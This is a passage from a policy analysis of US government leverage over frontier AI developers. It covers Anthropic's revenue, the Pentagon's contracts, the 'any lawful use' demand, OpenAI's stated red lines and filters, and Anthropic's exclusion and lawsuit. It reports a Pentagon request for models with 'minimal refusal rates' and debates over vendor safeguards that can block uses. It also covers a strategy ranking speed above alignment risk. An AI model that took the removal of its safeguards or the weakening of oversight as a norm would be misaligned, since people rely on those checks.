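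This objection is serious if administrations reverse one another's conditions before any practice becomes established, or if only the harmful terms last. Advocates can answer that some requirements appeal to all kinds of buyers. The Foundation for American Innovation, which wanted GSA to cut much of its draft, still favored a fixed core of rules on data protection, privacy and incident reporting. Such a core could remain in place after an election, but it consists mostly of protections for the government's own data. It would be harder to agree on how developers should test their models.

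### Whether vendors may set limits

Some defense officials and suppliers think that vendors should not restrict lawful government use of their products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued in February 2026 that a company that adds restrictions beyond the law is taking over the policymaking role of Congress, the president and the agencies. "That is not democratic," he said (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, calls a system in which executives decide such questions a "corporatocracy" (Fortune, 2026).

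Michael also argues on practical grounds that he cannot foresee every exception a department of three million people might need, and so cannot negotiate them all in advance (quoted in Pirate Wires). Fortune (2026) reports that he also worries that a rogue developer could sabotage a model the military relied on. He does want guardrails designed for military work.

Rozenshtein partly agrees with the principle, since nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. But he thinks a company may refuse work it finds objectionable and lose the contract as a result. Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, similarly calls such a disagreement normal bargaining, as long as the government responds only by buying elsewhere.

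Michael's view assumes that existing law is good enough to replace the vendor's limits. Rozenshtein doubts that it is, because legislators wrote surveillance law before AI could monitor millions of people at once. Schneier's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that people who find a military use of AI unacceptable should press for new legal restrictions on it. Michael's view also assumes that a refusal reflects the vendor's values. Tillipman points out that a vendor may block medical or legal questions because it does not trust the model's answers, so a buyer that removes the block may get wrong answers stated with confidence.

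Advocates of safety conditions can accept much of this position. An elected government that may reject a vendor's limits may also require outside testing or better protection for model weights, and it could do both in one contract. But it may not want those safety measures. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, as Tillipman describes it, presents governance requirements as barriers to rapid deployment and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment." A buyer with those priorities is unlikely to pay extra for safety testing or wait for it.

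### Too weak to help, too strong to trust

A critic cannot easily argue both that government business is too small to change how developers train and protect their models and that political terms in the same contracts will change the AI everyone else uses. If a developer can confine a testing requirement to a government version, it can usually confine an ideological one too. And if the government can make the whole industry adopt a bad rule, it should also be able to make it adopt a good safety requirement.

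The two complaints are easier to reconcile when the bad rule is cheaper to follow. The developer in the earlier example would give up $50 million a year in government profit rather than adopt an $80 million safety practice that it could not confine to government sales. But it would agree to relax a safeguard across all its products if that cost only $5 million and a separate version cost more. The cost of relaxing the safeguard includes any business lost when private customers leave because the product has become less safe, so it may be much higher than it first appears.

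A government can also do harm without affecting anyone else's product. It needs only one willing supplier to get an unrestricted model and use it to monitor its own citizens. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in March that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Setting a safety norm is much harder because nearly all the frontier developers have to adopt the practice, including those that would rather give up the contract.

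Tillipman doubts that contracts can limit government, but she is confident in their power over suppliers. She calls purchasing "highly effective at conscripting the market" that supplies AI to government. NetChoice's warning that companies may leave the federal market is a reason to doubt that power, because companies that leave escape its good and bad conditions alike. If NetChoice is right about the leading developers, safety terms would do little good outside government, and most of the damage from political terms would also be confined to government.

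## How much government business is worth to AI developers

The three-choice rule depends on V, the yearly profit a developer would give up by refusing a purchase condition. Companies do not publish that figure, so people arguing about the government's leverage usually compare a contract's size with the developer's revenue. For Anthropic, that ratio changed almost fiftyfold in a year and a half.

### The Pentagon contracts as a share of revenue

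In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on the company's later exclusion from federal business. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025). Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters, gives $3 billion for the end of May 2025. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives $9 billion for the end of 2025 and $47 billion for late May 2026.

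The table compares those run rates with the full ceiling and with $100 million, the most the agreement could bring in per year if the Pentagon spread its spending evenly.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | $200 million as a share | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | 20% | 10% |
| End of May 2025 | $3 billion | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 2.2% | 1.1% |
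| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% |

These shares are rough. The Pentagon may spend far less than a contract's ceiling, and a run rate far exceeds booked revenue when a company is growing this fast. Anthropic finished 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but booked only $4.59 billion for the year, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. $100 million would be 2.2% of that booked revenue and about 0.3% of the $35 billion that the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives for the twelve months to September 2026.

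Futurum Group also warns that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of some competitors. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies and records their fees as an expense. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates those fees at about 16 cents per dollar of such sales, which made up 47% of revenue in 2025. Subtracting the fees would reduce total revenue by about 8%, which is too little to matter here.

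OpenAI signed a contract with the same $200 million ceiling when it was already a bigger company. Mediafax puts OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024 and expected revenue at more than $12 billion in 2025, so the full contract would be 5.4% of 2024 revenue and less than 1.7% of 2025 revenue. Weber and Renbarger cite outside estimates of a $15 billion to $20 billion revenue run rate at the end of 2025, of which the contract would be 1.0% to 1.3%. A contract of this size mattered even less to Google, which has a huge business outside AI.

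Total federal spending on AI is harder to estimate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's figure of more than $2 billion is for fiscal 2022, before agencies were buying frontier models in any quantity, but it gives a sense of scale. That amount equals about 6% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026.

### What Anthropic told the court it could lose

Better evidence on V comes from the lawsuit Anthropic filed in March 2026 over its exclusion from federal business and its designation as a supply-chain risk. Three executives gave the court sworn estimates of the damage. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists them:

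- Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs sales to the public sector, had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public customers in 2026. He said it could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defense contractors cut ties.
- Ramasamy expected to lose more than $150 million of recurring revenue immediately, from existing and expected Defense Department contracts.
- Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers that depend on the department.
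- Rao estimated that the government's actions could reduce revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

Anthropic gave these estimates in a lawsuit while asking for an emergency order, so it had a reason to make the harm look large and hard to repair. Rao's total also depends on a guess about how likely each customer was to read the ban in the broadest way.

The estimates are still useful for comparing the two kinds of loss. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Sues Pentagon Over Supply-Chain Risk Blacklist* reports annualized revenue of $19 billion at the time of the suit. The $500 million from public customers was 2.6% of that, and the federal part must have been smaller, since Anthropic also sells to state governments and US allies. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the wider loss would be more than 10% of revenue. By Anthropic's account, exclusion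 could therefore cost it at least four times as much as losing every public customer.

Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, roughly thirteen times the figure for the same period of 2025. But this is a poor test of the executives' predictions, because the court suspended the government's measures on March 26, four weeks after they began. A ban that lasted all year might have done much more damage.

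The same growth has made public customers less important relative to private ones. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue from January to September 2026. That averages almost $1.7 billion each in nine months, more than three times what Anthropic had expected from the entire public sector in a year. A handful of companies asking for a safety practice would have more commercial influence than all of Anthropic's government buyers combined.

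### Leverage that a contract's value leaves out

The government can affect a developer's sales to government contractors. The designation required defense contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work (Fortune, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement went further and barred them from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

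Such a ban could be devastating if it extended to the cloud companies. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and ITPro puts the share sold through cloud providers at 48% for the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google also supply much of the computing power Anthropic uses to train and run its models. A government that could make cloud companies choose between their defense contracts and Anthropic would have leverage over about half of Anthropic's revenue and its ability to operate. Microsoft (2026), which sells to the government and also offers Anthropic's models, submitted a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a restraining order.

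However, the government may not have that power. In August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his authority in ordering the wider boycott, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. The dispute was still under appeal in late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*.

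Exclusion also worried customers with no obvious link to defense. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told the court that the dispute had disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million combined. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one. More than 100 business customers asked what the designation meant for them. In the first days of the dispute, Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that companies would put "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic. Smith's evidence was more concrete because he cited particular deals, though the delayed negotiations could still lead to sales.

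Rao said the government's actions would also make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The company needs a great deal of money, as Mint reports that it has purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. IBTimes UK cites reports that Anthropic hoped to raise up to $100 billion by selling shares to the public. If a dispute with the government lowered the share price by 1%, a $100 billion sale would raise $1 billion less, twice the yearly revenue Anthropic had expected from public-sector customers.

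A supplier also has its security credentials at stake. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 its models received the highest level of federal cloud-security certification for unclassified work. A developer with these approvals can compete for sensitive contracts that a newcomer cannot yet bid on. It loses that advantage if it stops selling to the government, though the approvals may still reassure a bank or a hospital. The approvals raise V mainly through future contracts. Ramasamy said that Anthropic's public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company projected billions of dollars from this business within five years.

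A company's standing with the officials who also regulate it is the hardest item to price. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns that its policy positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in public purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn investors about policy changes. Anthropic's list is more specific than most such warnings, and the government had already taken some of these actions against it.

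A supplier may also gain influence. Agencies that depend on a company's models have reason to consult it, and the company learns what officials want before it has to comply. The court noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Anthropic's Mythos model even while it defended the exclusion. This access probably matters more to a frontier developer than the revenue from any one contract, but it depends on having a model the government needs. Such a developer can also bargain over purchase conditions.

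### Integrators and smaller vendors

The government has much more leverage over companies that depend on public contracts. Suppose an integrator gets three-quarters of its $400 million revenue from federal agencies. Losing that business would probably put the company out of business, so it will accept almost any condition it can meet.

Trade associations told the court that after the government turned against Anthropic, their members were having to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. One Anthropic partner, which had been paying the company millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. Smith said the switch cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected future sales.

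An integrator with little bargaining power over a frontier developer can still switch to a competitor. A purchase condition that reaches the developer through integrators therefore works only if at least one competitor already meets it or is willing to.

Anthropic was closer to being a small vendor at the start of 2025, when the ceiling on its Pentagon contract would have equaled a fifth of its annualized revenue. A government's purchases give it the most leverage over developers while they are young, but it usually buys in quantity only after a product has succeeded in the private market.

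### When the business is large enough to matter

V is a profit, so the $500 million in expected public-sector revenue overstates it. At the 11% adjusted operating margin that Thezvi cites for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, $500 million of sales would yield $55 million of profit. The real loss would probably be larger, because a developer that loses its government customers saves the cost of serving them but still has to pay for training its models. If serving those customers cost half of the revenue, V would be $250 million.

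Mint's figures imply that Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $185 million a day. At that rate, the public-sector revenue it had expected for the whole year equals less than three days of sales. If a safety condition delayed a new model by 30 days, and that model would have raised sales by 10%, Anthropic would lose about $550 million in revenue, unless customers bought later. That loss would exceed a year of public-sector revenue, and frontier developers release several models a year.

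At this scale, ordinary government purchasing can cover the cost of safety practices that take up to tens of millions of dollars a year and do not delay a release. Giving outside testers access to a model, reporting incidents and hiring an independent auditor would probably qualify. A duty to hold back a model that fails a test could easily cost too much, and so could the most demanding protection for model weights if it slowed research. The revenue from government contracts would then be too small to change the developer's decision, even if the government were its biggest customer.

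The threat of exclusion raises V into the billions, if Rao's estimate is roughly right, and could cover the cost of much more expensive practices. Yet Anthropic turned the Pentagon down after Hegseth had threatened to exclude it. Under pressure, the company had agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions and kept only two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The business was evidently worth enough for Anthropic to make large concessions, but not to give up those two restrictions. The company says keeping them has cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026).

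Profit may not fully explain that refusal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that the models were not reliable enough for the two uses. A developer with such commitments may refuse to remove safeguards for an amount of government business that would easily persuade it to add one. V could therefore be large enough to secure a safety condition, even though it was too small to get safeguards removed in February 2026.

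If the August ruling survives the appeal, the government will have to rely mostly on the threat of buying elsewhere. That threat will grow if public-sector sales reach the billions Anthropic projected. But $3 billion a year would still be less than 9% of the company's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026, and the share would be even smaller if its private sales kept growing.

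## What the Pentagon obtained with its frontier AI contracts

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are a useful test of what a large buyer can get from frontier developers, although most of the text is still secret. The department has a budget of nearly a trillion dollars, and the "other transactions" it used let it negotiate almost any term.

### The 2025 awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards and announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a series of steps largely on its own (CDAO, 2025). In the announcement, the office praised the companies' work on the risks of AI but did not mention any safety condition.

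All four were prototype agreements, which pay a company to build and test a trial version. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists OpenAI's contract at $200 million but shows that the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 when it signed. The amount committed was still about $2 million at the end of March 2026, even though the Pentagon had extended the work by a year, to June 2027. HigherGov also lists Anthropic's contract at $200 million, with $1,999,998 on record.

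The Pentagon may have paid for later work through other agreements. But if these records are complete, it had committed only about 1% of the ceiling on OpenAI's contract by the time it demanded major changes to the companies' terms. In that case, most of its influence must have come from the business the companies hoped to win later, or from powers other than purchasing.

### What the companies had to deliver

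Much of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting," and to give the Pentagon access to their best language models.

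The Pentagon and the developers also agreed to exchange information. The Pentagon could give developers test datasets and briefings on its operations to help them develop their technology with military needs in mind. In return, the developers would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on how their models performed and predict where the technology was heading. Staff from all four companies would join officials in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis or a military operation. Google would also run seminars on "responsible AI."

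The companies' duty to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" comes closest to a safety practice. They had to help the Pentagon understand and prepare for the risks their next models might bring. According to the contracts, frontier developers already have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft," so the Pentagon was buying expertise it believed the companies had. The published passages do not require the companies to test for a particular danger or to hold back a model that fails such a test.

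Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She wants independent assessments instead. Her objection is a serious one for contract terms that rely on developer briefings, because a briefing gives the buyer no way to check the developer's claims.

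The public papers contain even less about security and testing. They do not show whether the developers had to take specific measures to protect their model weights. A later version of OpenAI's contract includes "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of special models on "national security problem sets," but it does not define those problems. The tests could be for safety or could only measure how useful the models are to the military.

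### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon soon moved from prototypes to mass use. On December 9, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that initially gave military personnel access to Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that staff could use it for research and writing, including with sensitive but unclassified information. Hegseth planned to offer leading models to all three million military and civilian personnel, at every level of classification. More than 1.3 million people had used the platform within five months.

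A platform of this size is attractive to developers and should also make it easier for the Pentagon to replace a supplier that refuses its terms.

The terms matched Hegseth's January 2026 order to write "any lawful use" language into AI contracts by July 8. The order was part of an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department. The strategy said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications.

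The strategy also named two "primary" criteria for choosing models. Suppliers had to be able to deliver their latest model within 30 days of its public release, and officials were to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity." The strategy had no similar criterion for testing dangerous capabilities or protecting model weights. It listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials should remove obstacles to rapid fielding, and it set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. A developer that took two months to test a military version of its model would do worse under these criteria than one that delivered an untested version in three weeks.

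The Pentagon also appears to have wanted models that rarely refuse a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one contract document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the department proposed this language in a draft, but the company rejected it and the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI.

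A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not the final text. OpenAI signed a paper on February 6 agreeing to an expanded version of the contract with the same number, but that does not establish which wording it accepted. In the next version, dated February 27, the text under the same heading is completely redacted. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what it obtained.

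### What OpenAI accepted and which limits it kept

*A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its model for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons that kill without a human decision. The blog post relies on public and private sources rather than the contract's text. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted broader terms for classified work. Anthropic refused to give up the two limits, and on February 27 OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon.

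OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract, which allow the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes." But OpenAI says it kept three "red lines." The table shows how the company says it will enforce them.

| OpenAI's stated limit | Published contract wording | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with personal data bought from companies | OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff; the Pentagon's intelligence agencies need a separate agreement |
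| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | The model runs only in the cloud, not on weapons or other devices in the field |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions for which the same rules require human approval | OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff |

The contract wording on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's stated limit because it applies only where another rule requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) points out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which leaves officials considerable room to decide what is appropriate.

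OpenAI says that later rule changes would not matter because its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed. The published extracts only partly support this. A sentence about testing dates the weapons directive, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. Other parts of the contract may resolve this.

The first version of the agreement left a gap on surveillance. Fortune (2026) reports that legal experts questioned whether existing law would prevent the government from using AI to analyze Americans' data on a large scale. On March 2, OpenAI published additional wording that covers data bought from companies. A day later, Axios reported that the two sides had agreed to it but had not formally signed it. The new wording prohibits "deliberate" tracking, so it may still allow the government to analyze information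 about Americans that it collects while pursuing someone else. Warren asked Hegseth whether the department's agreements permit this.

Because the contract wording is so loose, OpenAI's technical safeguards are important. The company runs the model in the cloud and screens its use with classifiers, programs that check for forbidden requests or answers. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers as it sees fit and does not have to supply a model without safeguards. These safeguards are stronger than a written promise because OpenAI can block a use before it happens. But a classifier may not be able to detect what an answer will be used for. An analyst's request to compare two lists of names, for example, might be part of a lawful foreign investigation or of domestic surveillance.

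OpenAI's last safeguard is its staff with security clearances. The contract allows OpenAI engineers to work in combat commands and other "warfighting support settings," and the company says cleared safety researchers will also be involved. The February 27 version has a section called "System Oversight," but the government redacted all of it, so outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's staff can see every use of the model or stop one they object to. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

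### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it named seven companies in the morning: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the NVIDIA-backed startup Reflection. It added Oracle later that day. Anthropic was not on the list.

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that all eight suppliers will provide their technology for "lawful operational use." It does not mention any limits the suppliers kept or any safety tests they had to pass. The department says that having several suppliers will keep it from depending on one. Warren cites a *New York Times* report that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

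Outsiders know much less about Google's and xAI's terms than about OpenAI's. xAI had already agreed in February to supply its Grok models for classified systems. Neither company answered The Intercept's questions about its contracts. The documents released for the two companies do not contain a "System Oversight" section like OpenAI's, but their contracts for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, could include similar terms. The public record shows that both companies accepted a "lawful use" standard, but not whether they kept any limits of their own or how they would enforce them.

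Congress had little more information. Warren wrote on July 6 that the department had given no details of the eight agreements beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, despite earlier requests. She asked for the agreements' full text, any differences between the companies' terms, and the tests the department uses to compare models. She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. That choice suggests the department did not require a record of safe public releases, though it could have tested the startup's work privately.

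### The June 2026 national security memorandum

On June 5, President Trump extended the Pentagon's position to the intelligence agencies in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system their missions depend on. Companies must also be unable to disable or degrade such a system, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

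This could conflict with the safeguards OpenAI says it kept. On a broad reading, a classifier that blocks a military request prevents a use of the system, and a major update to the classifier could count as a material change. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in its model might then need the government's approval before fixing it. The memorandum came more than three months after OpenAI's agreement, and it is not clear how the department has reconciled them.

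The memorandum's rule on ending contracts applies to companies that show a "pattern of conduct" against its policies, so a single refusal should not be enough to trigger it. Because the rule also covers subcontractors, a developer could not avoid it by selling through an integrator. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year when national security requires it, for example to test a company's model or share intelligence about threats, but they must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

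The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign-policy think tank, interprets this rule as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and says many see it as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements.

Those policies also include some safety goals. Systems must be reliable and controllable, so an agency could in principle use the same rule to drop a company that kept supplying unreliable models. But the memorandum makes the government responsible for developing standard tests and basic security practices. It also proposes partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced models from theft and copying. The government could share intelligence, help vet staff and improve data center security. Developers do not lose contracts for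 declining this help.

### Which practices the Pentagon changed

The clearest change was in usage restrictions. In 2025 the Pentagon apparently accepted a contract with explicit limits, and by May 2026 it had eight agreements for lawful use with no publicly stated exceptions. The Pentagon had demanded this change in its January strategy, so it very probably caused much of it. But developers had already begun loosening their restrictions. OpenAI removed its ban on military use in 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban in 2025. Both did so before signing their Pentagon contracts, so the contracts could not have caused those decisions, though the prospect of defense work may have influenced them.

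The prospect of a Pentagon contract may also have led OpenAI to do some safety work, such as building classifiers and arranging for cleared staff. The company says it had stayed out of classified deployments because its safeguards were not ready, and that it worked hard to prepare them. But OpenAI decided for itself what was good enough, and these safeguards protect only the government's version of its service.

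No public document shows that the Pentagon made a developer's safety practices a condition of any award. The redacted text could contain such a condition, but the timing of the government's testing agreements with developers suggests that the Pentagon did not require even those agreements. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, but Tillipman notes that the Commerce Department announced those with Google and xAI only on May 5, 2026, almost ten months after the two companies won their Pentagon contracts. The sponsors of a Senate bill also seem to think the Pentagon lacks basic information, since they want large AI contractors to report who has access to their model weights (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

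The contracts are therefore a fair test of the Pentagon's power to remove restrictions. They show little about its power to improve safety, because it does not seem to have asked for much on safety. Relaxing a usage policy for one customer costs a company little. The Pentagon might not have been able to obtain something as expensive as better protection for model weights, but it could probably have made a CAISI testing agreement a condition of the 2025 awards, since two of the winners already had one and the other two signed within a year anyway.

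## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over usage restrictions

Anthropic was the only one of the four companies with 2025 Pentagon contracts that rejected the "any lawful use" term. The administration then tried to bar it from federal business. The lawsuits that followed have produced the clearest rulings so far on what the US government may do to a supplier that rejects a contract term.

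### What each side wanted

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Most of what is known about the dispute comes from an August 2026 order by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin writes that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

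Those two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it. OpenAI, by its own account, kept filters that can block forbidden requests, which would give it more practical control than Anthropic had. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI anyway. This suggests the Pentagon cared at least as much about who sets the terms as about whether a model might refuse an order.

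In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. From early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

Amodei defended the surveillance restriction by arguing that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. He defended the weapons restriction by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The weapons argument is a supplier's warning about its own product, but the surveillance argument is partly a judgment about whether the law is good enough. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon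 move to another supplier if it wished.

The Pentagon held that a vendor may not limit lawful military operations. Michael's best practical example was a December 4 meeting at which, he says, Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. But Michael had a point about the exceptions, because a commander in the middle of an attack cannot wait for a company to respond.

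Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay, and news reports quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying his department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars." The publicity later became central to the court cases.

### The ultimatum and the exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950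 law lets the government direct private companies' production for national defense.

The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei replied in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Several agencies cut off access to Claude that day, and the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons program soon sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

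The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letters the same day, and the two sides never signed the contract.

### Two statutes and two courts

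Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic received a letter under each. One, a 2010 law (section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code), lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress.

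The 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, allows any executive agency to exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The exclusion provision is section 4713 of Title 41. According to Notice & Comment, officials had rarely used this law, and the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing channels.

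According to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, a company that wants to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law must file directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. In California it challenged the president's order, Hegseth's ban on business with contractors and the designation under the 2010 law, and in Washington it challenged the exclusion under the 2018 law.

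### The California rulings

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily suspended the measures before her. The General Services Administration restored access to Anthropic's models on April 3, according to Mondaq. During the case, government lawyers conceded that the designation under the 2010 law was much narrower than Hegseth's post. They said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the designation did not stop them from using it under a general license to write software for a military system.

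Lin made most of her findings permanent on August 27. She granted summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism. Lin relied on several pieces of evidence:

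- Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and virtue-signaling.
- Michael's memo counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.
- The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern.
- The penalties came one day after Amodei's public refusal, although the private negotiations had been polite.

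The government argued that a private refusal would have led to the same result. Lin rejected this argument because Anthropic had been refusing privately for months and the Pentagon had kept negotiating.

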